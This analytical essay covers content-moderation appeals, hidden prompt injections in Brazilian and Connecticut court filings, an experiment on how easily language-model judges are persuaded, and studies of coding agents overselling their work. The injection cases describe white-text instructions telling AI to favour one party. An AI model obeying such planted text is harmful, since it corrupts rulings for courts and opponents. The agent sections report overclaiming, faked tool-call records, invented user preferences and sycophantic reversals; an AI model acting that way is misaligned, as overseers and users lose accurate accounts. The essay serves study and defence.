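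Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. People whose posts broke no rule are more likely to appeal, so they appeal 600 of the 1,000 mistaken removals, while other users appeal 1,400 of the remaining 9,000. A second reviewer ignores the users' explanations, re-examines each appealed post and judges them all correctly. The platform restores 600 of the 2,000 appealed posts, or 30%.

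In this example, the 30% reversal rate is also three times the share of removals that were wrong, because the users who appealed weren't typical. The rate doesn't apply to users who didn't appeal, and a particular user can't use it to predict what a better-written appeal would achieve.

Meta's educational exercise makes the selection of appeals harder to interpret. A user with a good case might choose the exercise because it reliably avoids the strike, while an appeal might fail. If many users do this, the reversal rate could fall even if Meta's decisions and the quality of the appeals stay the same.

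Initial moderation decisions can be wrong. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that Meta blamed its own systems for restrictions on the No Kings coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and Brazilian President Lula's campaign.

An even clearer example is a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man with batons. Meta had put the cartoon in a bank of forbidden images, so its software automatically removed copies that users posted. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. The Oversight Board decided the case in 2022, before Meta let users add context to their appeals, so persuasive explanations can hardly have been why they won. The cartoon didn't belong in the bank, but Meta left it there until the Board took up the case, despite the successful appeals.

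The Appeals Centre describes a case in which Facebook removed a nude picture by a Czech photographer, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. Anyone could settle the question by looking at the picture, however well the photographer had written the complaint.

Sometimes the result depends on whether the user can reach a person rather than on how the appeal is worded. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn. According to Constantin, nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. In the Oversight Board's account case, a journalist got Meta to review threats against her only because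 she knew people who worked there.

Comparing users who added context with those who didn't would not solve the problem. Users with a real explanation have more reason to give one, so they would probably win more often even if reviewers ignored what they wrote.

Meta may have data for a somewhat better comparison. For about three months in 2023, Facebook users could add context to their appeals and Instagram users couldn't. If reversals rose on Facebook during those months and stayed level on Instagram, the new option might explain the rise. To test this, Meta would have to publish monthly reversal rates for each platform and check whether the option changed who appealed. Even then, the comparison would measure only the effect of allowing explanations, not the effect of wording them well.

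### Testing the wording of an appeal

None of these reversal rates comes from an experiment that kept the post fixed and changed only the appeal. They also don't show whether users share successful wording. Constantin describes Reddit forums full of people whose accounts Meta has deleted. A template that worked could spread quickly there, but the article mentions only their complaints. Many similar appeals wouldn't prove that people were copying each other, because Meta offers every user the same explanations to choose from.

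A platform could run the experiment on closed cases, so that it wouldn't affect any real user. It would first ask a panel of experienced moderators who speak the language of the posts to decide which ones broke the rules. The panel would see each user's earlier posts and the replies, but not the appeal.

Researchers would then write several appeals for each post. One would give no explanation, another would state the user's purpose plainly, and a third would present the same facts more skilfully. For posts that did break the rules, the plain and skilful versions would both make the same false claim, for example that the post was satire. The researchers would randomly assign the versions to reviewers, and no reviewer would see the same post twice. They could repeat the test with a judge model in place of the reviewers, much as other researchers have presented rival arguments to language models.

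They would need to report results separately for posts that should have been restored and posts that shouldn't. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, with the following results.

| Appeal | Deserving posts restored | Other posts restored | All posts restored | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Skilful | 75% | 35% | 55% | 70% |

Skilful wording would help users here by raising the reversal rate from 40% to 55%, but it would not make the reviewers more accurate. For each additional post they rightly restored, they would also restore one that should have stayed down. If the second column had stayed at 20%, the wording would have helped the reviewers too, and a platform would have good reason to teach it to everyone.

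The version without an explanation would show whether the option to add context is useful. If plain explanations get many deserving posts restored and few others, a stated purpose is still good evidence, even though anyone can claim it. If they help deserving and undeserving posts equally, Meta would do better to have its reviewers look at what the user posted before the removal.

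## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States caught people hiding instructions in their filings, where software might read them but a human reader wouldn't. Unlike even a false explanation in a content appeal, such a prompt injection gives a reviewer no claim to weigh.

### The petition in Parauapebas

A worker in Parauapebas, a city in northern Brazil, claimed about R$842,500 for three years of unregistered employment. His two lawyers signed a petition containing a sentence addressed to artificial intelligence, in white type on a white background. On 12 May 2026 the labour judge fined the lawyers 10% of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000, and reported them to the bar association. Sagin describes this in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* as Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers for prompt injection. Sagin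 chairs the AI committee of the bar association in another state, Mato Grosso.

The court processes filings with Galileu, a generative AI system used by labour courts in several parts of Brazil. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* cites a report by the news outlet G1 that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious text. Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* says that a court clerk exposed the sentence by changing the font colour. Both accounts could be true if the clerk was following up the alert.

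The hidden sentence asked for a weak defence against the petition. Since the defendant's lawyers write the defence, the instruction, taken literally, was aimed at their software, although Lerer treats the court's software as the target. The judge found that the petitioner's lawyers meant to influence any AI system "used by the opposing party or by the court itself", in the translation Zeller quotes, so that it would produce either a superficial response or a biased draft judgment. Neither Lerer nor Zeller gives the petitioner's lawyers' explanation or mentions an appeal.

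The defendant never filed a defence, so the hidden instruction could not have weakened one. The worker won part of his claim. The judge held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document, but he considered the lack of concrete harm and set the fine at half the legal maximum. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to punish lawyers, but the judge decided that this protection is for lawyers representing a client and doesn't cover sabotage of the court. He did not fine the worker, who had no part in drafting the petition.

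A fine of 10% may not deter many lawyers by itself. Suppose a hidden instruction that nobody notices raises the expected award by 2% of the claim. The lawyers and client together would then gain from trying it unless courts caught at least one attempt in six. But the lawyers pay the whole fine, receive only part of any award and risk their licences, so a lower detection rate might deter them.

### Later cases in Brazil

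In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for putting hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused the lawyer's urgent request to suspend the fines. The bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer from practice while it investigated a similar allegation, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

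Brazil's Supreme Court found its first case of hidden instructions in September. The court's technology staff alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in a filing, each more than 400 words long. The lawyer for a public employee who was trying to keep her job after a dispute about racial quotas admitted writing them. He said that his client hadn't known and that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts hadn't examined his argument. On 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*). Less than a week later, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000. That lawyer's client was accused of taking part in the attack on government buildings on 8 January 2023 (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*).

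The hidden passages in Zanin's case were mostly arguments for the client, along with the result the lawyer wanted. A lawyer may openly include all of that in a petition. The misconduct was hiding it, because the other side couldn't see the arguments and respond to them.

In a technical note, CIJMG (2026), the intelligence centre of Brazil's Minas Gerais courts, classes hidden prompts as a form of procedural fraud and says the most effective barrier is a judge's own caution when using AI. The courts in the state of Acre adopted the note in July, together with a security protocol from a federal court (CIJAC, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

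Caution works only if the judge reads the filing itself. Sagin writes that most Brazilian court systems rely on human review and don't appear to filter out hidden text automatically. A judge who reads only a summary will struggle to tell that a hidden sentence influenced the summary, just as the VA's quality reviewers missed faults in the summary sheets.

### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

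Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In late July 2026 he filed two documents containing instructions, in tiny white text, for any AI system to agree with him and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the court had already denied the motion that the hidden text supported.

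The two filings had more white space than his others. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* says someone working for the court noticed this. Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026) says Judge Walter Spader noticed it himself while reading on paper. In both accounts, a person found the hidden text without help from an AI system.

Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. Elliott then hid text again, including on the morning of the hearing, although the later messages were jokes and a link to a video. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that Elliott told the judge he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anybody was reading them. He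 said he had copied part of the instruction into the second filing by mistake.

Elliott later told 404 Media that there were only two possible outcomes. If the court had no AI system, nobody would discover the text, and if it had one, the text would confirm that the system had processed the document. But a person found the text, an outcome he left out. An AI system could also have read the text and ignored it, and then he would have learned nothing from his audit. Testing whether a court uses AI also doesn't require telling the AI to rule in one's favour.

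Elliott's worry about one-word denials is easier to understand. A litigant who gets no reasons can't tell whether anyone considered the argument, just as a survivor can't if the VA's letter doesn't list the evidence. But he could have asked the court openly. Spader likewise said that Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI "in plain, visible words", and that hiding the instruction was evidence of a malicious purpose.

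The judge did not believe the explanation. On 6 August he ruled that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opponent, and that both must be able to see what it contains. He compared the hidden text to a party's private communication with a judge, which the other side has no chance to answer. He added that the court did not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had not affected any ruling, but that the attempt was still wrong.

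Connecticut already had a rule requiring people to check what AI tools produce for court filings. Spader acknowledged that it didn't cover tampering with what goes into a tool, so he relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its proceedings. He also cited a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection in support.

Elliott must now file his documents on paper. His lawsuit continues, and he may still use AI to prepare his filings if he checks the results. Spader called the paper requirement the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the problem. It is a lighter burden than the Brazilian lawyers' fines, which seems fair for someone without legal training, though he had ignored a direct warning. Elliott objected that paper doesn't necessarily prevent hidden text, because the court may scan it afterwards.

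### Why a model may obey a document

The software that prepares a document for a language model usually extracts the words stored in the file, whatever their colour or size. The model can therefore read text that is too faint or too small for a judge to notice on the page.

The model also receives the operator's request and the document as one sequence of text. A clerk might ask for a summary of a petition that contains an instruction to do something else. Developers can mark where the request ends and the document starts, and they train models to give the request priority. But the model has learned this priority from examples, and no separate mechanism prevents a sentence in the document from influencing its output. Sagin compares this to a handwriting expert who finds a note among the pages with instructions to certify the signature as genuine. The expert knows that the note didn't come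 from the judge, but a model has to infer from the text who is entitled to give it instructions.

Removing every instruction from a document wouldn't solve this, because some instructions are legitimate, such as a lease's payment terms or a petition's request for a particular result. Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling he cited. If that was the Parauapebas ruling, in which the judge quoted the lawyers' hidden sentence, Gemini had to translate that sentence without obeying or omitting it.

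Sagin advises lawyers to tell the model in advance to treat an attached document only as material to analyse. This takes little effort and probably helps, but the warning is still only text that the model has to weigh against other text. Sagin says that newer models are better at resisting simple attacks but that none is immune.

404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case, and it ruled against him. When the reporter asked about prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but the court's clerk had already denied the relief he wanted, so ChatGPT might have ruled against him for reasons unrelated to the hidden text. It also mentioned the hidden text only after a leading question. A better test would submit the same motion many times, with and without the hidden text, and compare the decisions.

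### Attempts that nobody has found

These court cases show that people have tried prompt injection and that courts have caught some of the attempts. They don't provide evidence that it has ever changed a judgment. For that to happen, someone has to run the filing through an AI system, the system has to read the hidden text and follow it, and a person has to accept the result. Spader's court didn't use AI to review filings, and Zanin says he doesn't use it in his analyses. In Parauapebas, Galileu reportedly blocked the text.

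But the known cases would look like this even if prompt injection often worked. A successful instruction produces a summary or draft that looks ordinary, so nobody has a reason to inspect the file. Courts are also likely to notice mainly the clumsy attempts, such as those that leave odd gaps on the page.

We also cannot estimate the number of attempts from the number of detections, because nobody knows the detection rate. The six cases above would imply about twelve attempts if courts catch half of them, or about 600 if they catch one in a hundred.

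Brazil could learn more about how many filings contain hidden instructions by searching its archives. Its National Justice Council keeps a database called Codex, which by 2023 held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text, according to Sagin. Hidden sentences should be as easy to search there as visible ones. A search for passages addressed to AI systems would miss those with unexpected wording, but it would give a minimum count. No such search seems to have been published.

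Academic authors tried this before the lawyers did. In 2025, journalists found research papers with hidden text asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports "persistent vulnerabilities" in AI review systems tested on papers that contained deliberate manipulation. This is better evidence that manipulation can work than the court cases provide, although it comes from tests and not from real decisions about papers.

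### Showing people and software the same page

The most direct defence is to give the model only the text a person can see. The court's software can turn each page into an image and then recognise the letters in it. Invisible text won't appear in the image, so the model never receives it. Sagin says few systems work this way, because modern software usually extracts the stored text when a file contains it. Extraction is also more accurate, since software that recognises letters from an image can misread a digit in a sum of money or a date.

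A court could instead extract the text as usual, compare it with the text recognised from the image, and send any large difference to a clerk. This would preserve evidence of the attempt, which a system that reads only the image would discard unnoticed. There would be some false alarms, since files can contain invisible text for honest reasons, such as picture descriptions for blind readers, but a clerk could usually dismiss these quickly.

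People can also check the text that the machine reads. The law firm Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises litigators to inspect the text extracted from filings and from documents they receive from the other side. This would protect opponents as well as the court, which matters because the hidden sentence in the Parauapebas filing called for a weak defence.

All of these checks look for differences between two versions of a document, so they miss anything that is the same in both. An instruction to AI systems that a lawyer writes in ordinary black type will pass the comparison and reach the model, although the judge and the opponent can at least see it and object. A court can hardly forbid advocates to argue well, and visible persuasion passes too. For example, a petition that puts its strongest point first, describes a weak one confidently and leaves out an awkward letter is the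 same on the screen and in the extracted text.

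## An experiment with rival advocates before language-model judges

A court can screen a petition for hidden text, but the visible argument may still sway a judge model more than it should. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using summaries of real appeals. Four language models argued the cases and 20 judge models decided them, and every judge favoured some advocates over others.

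Some parties may soon depend on the answer. Suttle (2026) reports in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, that the American Arbitration Association launched a service in 2026 in which an AI system takes the lead in deciding and a person reviews the decision.

Suttle and Lillis think a judge should be open to persuasion. A judge who has settled on an answer before hearing the parties doesn't give them a fair hearing. But if the judge sides with whoever argues best, the party who can afford the better advocate gets an advantage unrelated to the merits.

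### Appeals that divided the judges

Suttle and Lillis used 15 decisions in which at least one appeal judge had dissented. Easy cases would not reveal much, because a competent judge should get them right whoever argues them. Five of the decisions came from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

The method comes from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025). US federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges. When a panel splits two to one, experts have disagreed about the same case, so the question is probably hard.

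A split also means that nobody can confidently mark a model's answer as right or wrong, because one changed vote on a panel of three would have reversed the result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models 500 such questions, 20 times each, and each model gave conflicting answers to between 11% and 50% of them. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound reasoning in any. The answer to one question, for instance, depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models' answers were inconsistent on that point.

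The experiment can therefore show that a better advocate changes verdicts, but not whether the new verdicts are better or worse.

### How the trials worked

The advocates were GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Pro from Google. Suttle and Lillis wanted a mix of strong and weak advocates, and early tests had suggested that some of these models were more convincing than others. Each advocate received a summary of the facts and the legal question, and wrote up to 300 words for one side. The instructions were to make the strongest argument possible while staying honest and faithful to the facts.

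Each advocate wrote five arguments for each side of each case from this information. It wrote another five for each side with the help of a summary of the arguments from the real case. That makes 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 in all.

In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. It had to reason step by step and name the party that should win. The 20 judges formed ten pairs, and one judge in each pair was set up to reason more than the other. All 20 received the same prompts, for about 24,000 trials in total.

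Each advocate argued for a randomly assigned side. If a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half of its trials, even if the judge always favored, say, the employer over the employee. An advocate that won much more often must have won the extra trials because of what it wrote.

The number of trials makes luck an unlikely explanation for the main results, but the trials cover only 15 disputes, and another 15 might give different results. The advocates also could not answer each other. The win rates don't separate honest skill from dishonesty, so an advocate could have won by stretching a fact or inventing a precedent.

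### Measuring persuadability

Suppose two advocates meet in n trials before the same judge and win m₁ and m₂ of them. Suttle and Lillis define the judge's pairwise persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the difference is 50, and dividing it by twice the number of trials gives 0.25. This is how far the stronger advocate's 75% win rate is above the 50% it would get from a judge who ignored the advocates. The measure runs from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. To calculate a judge's average persuadability, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences for all six pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

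The judges' averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. GPT-5.1 was generally the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least. The strongest advocate beat the weakest about 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and over 90% of the time before the most persuadable, a chat model from DeepSeek.

The large commercial models resisted better than that, but the choice of advocate still affected their decisions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 73% of trials. Suppose this judge decided disputes between tenants and landlords whose cases were equally good on average, and the tenants used the weakest advocate while the landlords used the strongest. The tenants would win 27% of the disputes. If they switched to the landlords' advocate, they would win about half, even though the facts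 of their cases were the same.

The averages slightly overstate how persuadable the judges are. The formula counts every difference as positive, so a judge that ignored the advocates would still score about 0.04 by chance over the 600 trials in each average. All 20 judges scored significantly higher than chance would produce, but chance may account for part of the lowest scores.

Larger models were usually less persuadable than smaller ones from the same company. Extra reasoning lowered the score in five of six comparisons among the large commercial models, but it often raised the score of small ones. All these judges were 2025 models. Developers have since released much stronger ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with them.

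### Two reasons for a low score

A judge can score near zero either because it forms its own view of each case and keeps to it whoever argues, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks a winner more or less at random. Each advocate would win about half of its trials before either kind of judge, but only the first kind is fit to decide cases.

GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average when set to minimal reasoning, and it seems to have been choosing largely at random. If a judge's decisions depend on the case itself, it should favour the same party in most trials of that case. When the advocates had seen only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, but GPT-5 nano did so in only 8.

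### Reversing the order of the arguments

Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. Although the order was legally irrelevant, reversing it changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in this test, changed the fewest verdicts. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed the most, exceeding the roughly 50% expected from a judge that decided at random.

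Some judges favoured the party in one position. Mistral Small, for example, chose the party it read about first in only 35% of trials. A judge can also depend heavily on the order without favouring either position overall. GPT-5 nano chose whichever party came first in some trials and whichever came second in others, and these tendencies balanced out, so it chose the first party 51% of the time.

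A low average lean toward first or second place is therefore only partly reassuring. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when choosing between two answers, departed from an even split between the two positions by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 19 points for the small model Qwen3 8B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) instead measured how often verdicts changed, and found that swapping the order of two summaries changed between 24% and 53% of the choices by four judge models, although some of the summaries may have been about equally good.

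Some verdicts would have changed even if the arguments had stayed in the same order, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suttle and Lillis checked this by repeatedly giving each judge the cases without any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, the answers can differ in almost 15% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the 11% of Gemini's verdicts that changed when the order was reversed may be ordinary inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so at most about 6% of pairs should differ, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts. Order probably affects that judge's verdicts. Running each prompt twice with the arguments in the same order would have been a better check.

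The order of evidence also affects people's judgments. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. Each read simplified versions of real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The people and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by about 0.4 points.

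Going last isn't always an advantage, though. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the true side of a debate 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An advocate would have to test each judge to know which position to prefer.

A court could run every case in both orders and send those with conflicting verdicts to a person. For hard cases like these, a person would have to review 11% to 18% of the verdicts from the large commercial models. Running both orders wouldn't remove the better advocate's advantage, because a persuasive argument can win in either position.

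### Hearing only one side

Courts usually hear both parties, but nobody writes to the IRS to oppose a taxpayer's request for relief, or to the VA to oppose a veteran's claim. Usually, nobody argues against an AI agent's report on its own work either.

To see how judges respond to a single advocate, Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide the cases without arguments. They then gave it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. In one version, the judge did not see its first decision. In the other, it saw that decision, followed by a user message with the argument.

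The table compares some of the judges. The first column of figures covers the trials in the main experiment where advocates had seen only the facts. Judges in that experiment heard both sides.

| Judge | Average persuadability, both sides heard | Verdicts changed by one side, starting afresh | Verdicts changed by one side, with the earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 11% |
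| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.13 | 29% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 93% | 69% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5.1 and Magistral Small, a small model from Mistral, scored almost the same when given both sides' arguments. When they were given only one side's argument and started afresh, GPT-5.1 changed 17% of its verdicts and Magistral changed 86%. Most likely, GPT-5.1 had its own view of the cases, while Magistral was persuaded by almost any argument and couldn't choose well between two. Someone who tested these models only on two-sided disputes might wrongly conclude that they were equally suited to deciding one-sided claims.

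Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted one-sided arguments well in a new conversation. When the same kind of argument came as a user's reply to its own earlier answer, it abandoned that answer in more than half the cases, although the facts were the same and the only change was that somebody seemed to disagree. The other Claude models behaved similarly. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. A judge that hears two opposing parties has no single user to agree with.

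If such a model decided benefit claims, a claimant might gain more from objecting to a refusal than from improving the first letter. The agency could prevent this by having the model decide each objection without seeing its earlier answer, though that would be the wrong policy for Qwen3-32B, which changed fewer verdicts when it could see its earlier answer.

These results don't show whether a second advocate brings a judge closer to the truth, because the cases have no agreed answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions about unfamiliar science and technology instead. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Other people questioned a single copy, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and their accuracy did not improve.

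Judge models benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started with mostly correct answers, so the advocates had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that the advantage of two speakers over one was smaller for a larger judge, because the larger judge did better with a single speaker. An opposing advocate may therefore help weak judges most, if they can compare the two arguments.

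A party's own statement can also backfire. In Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), 20 models, including several from 2026, played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, and for 15 of the 20 models it made verdicts harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a milder verdict after 8% of the statements and a harsher one after 14%. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, so the statements added evidence as well as emotion, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which tested how GPT applies legal rules, the model did not favour the more sympathetic party.

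### Legal content and style

An advocate may win by raising a point the judge would otherwise have missed, which gives the judge better material for a decision. It may also win by presenting the same points more attractively, without improving the material the judge has to work with.

If weak advocates lose because they miss points, showing them the arguments from the real case should narrow the gap. Average persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges when the advocates had these arguments, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

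Suttle and Lillis then had each of two advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, argue against itself, with one version having seen the real arguments and the other only the facts. Across four judges, the version that had seen the arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, taking between 51% and 68% of the trials. Seeing the arguments helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, which would make sense if the weaker advocate had been missing points. The results suggest that legal content has some effect on the judges' decisions, though the eight match-ups aren't fully independent because the judges decided the same 15 cases.

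Differences in knowledge of the real arguments probably don't explain most of the gap between advocates. The strongest advocate kept most of its lead over the weakest even when both had seen the same summary of those arguments. Style may explain that lead, but so may choosing better points to develop in 300 words.

The judges were also usually easier to persuade in the American cases than in the Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as another sign that content matters, because language models have more knowledge of American law and can better recognise a good argument about it. But they acknowledge that such knowledge could also make a judge harder to persuade. There were only five cases from each country, so the difference may come from the cases themselves.

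Making more points did not help with every judge. The small Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, sided with the advocate who made more points 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, with less reasoning, did so only 43% of the time. Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But advocates may argue from purpose mostly when the wording is against them, so this result doesn't mean they should avoid it. The labels, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned, are also uncertain. Two human assistants who tried the same task agreed on the number of points in only one of 50 texts.

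Style can change the scores that judge models give, even when a right answer exists. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive phrases led older models to give higher scores to incorrect maths solutions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as reviewers of scientific papers and found that changes in presentation shifted scores selectively, sometimes downwards.

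Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of a case, to see whether lawyers would find the same arguments convincing as the judge models did. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The models may be responding to features that lawyers don't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing, so their preferences are a weak standard for judging the models.

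Experienced judges would be a better comparison, but nobody knows whether they are more or less persuadable than these models. Suttle notes that testing this would require experiments on judges. Until someone runs them, a court that hands decisions to a model can't tell whether it is increasing or reducing the advantage of having a good lawyer.

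## What AI agents report about their own work

Unlike Suttle and Lillis's judges, a monitor that reads an agent's whole transcript also sees material from the agent's tools. The value of that material as evidence depends on how much the agent controlled it.

### Who wrote each line of a transcript

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice when they double-click the "Pay" button, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix this. A shortened transcript might contain seven lines.

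| Line | Contents | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to stop the double charges | The owner |
| 2 | Reasoning: "I'll check whether the order is already paid before charging the card" | The agent |
| 3 | Results of the shop's existing tests: 41 passed, 1 failed (refunds) | The environment, running the developers' tests |
| 4 | New code with the comment "prevents double charging" | The agent |
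| 5 | A new test that pays for an order, waits for the payment to finish and tries to pay again | The agent |
| 6 | Result of the new test: 1 passed | The environment, running the agent's test |
| 7 | Final report: "Customers can no longer be charged twice. All tests pass." | The agent |

The repair doesn't work. The two clicks arrive a fraction of a second apart, so the shop's software checks the order twice before it has recorded either payment and charges the card both times. The agent's test waits for the first payment to finish, so it never recreates the problem.

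Lines 2, 4, 5 and 7 are the agent's own statements and work. A later developer might take the comment in line 4 as a description of something that works. Line 3 is close to an independent record, because the shop's developers wrote those tests before the agent started.

Line 6 is harder to classify because the testing software printed a true result, but the agent chose what the test would cover. The agent then claims more in its final report than the record supports, since only one test passed after the change and the agent never reran the refund test that had failed.

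A tool's output can even consist of the agent's own words. If an agent runs a script that only prints "42 passed", the tool returns "42 passed", and a monitor has to read the script to find out where the words came from. In one 2026 incident, agents faked records of tool calls, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

In real sessions, too, agents often cite genuine results that don't support their claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the service it had to connect to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds in that test, and the agent told the user that it should now start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent reported that a repair was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

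*FeatureArc* (2026) compared agents' own test results with hidden tests as the agents built software features in stages. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. Among runs at the same stage of the same task, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time if the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% if it had failed. A monitor that treated an agent's passing test as proof that the work was correct would therefore often be wrong.

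### Overselling in ordinary use

The research lab Transluce measured how often agents exaggerate in everyday work. Its 2026 study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, covers about 8,600 coding sessions. Just over half came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with agents, and the rest from the lab's own work.

The study counted an agent as overselling its work if a reasonable user would conclude that the work was better, more complete or better checked than the evidence in the transcript supported. The agent didn't have to intend this, but it had to have the information to give an accurate account. A caveat cleared the agent only if it named the specific gap, for example "I couldn't test this in a browser".

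In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices and record the answers, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent treated each one as a decision, wrote up a list of the user's supposed preferences and saved it for other agents to follow. The user asked where the answers had come from. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link.

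Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts using a written rubric. The researchers tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, read the cases judged severe, compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and revised the rubric. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The mild verdicts, which make up most of the total, got less scrutiny.

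The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, including severe cases in 1.8%. It found overselling in 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions, including severe cases in 0.1%. The study also gives rates for six Claude models on SWE-chat.

| Model | Sessions | Share with overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 62.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 54.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 487 | 39.6% |
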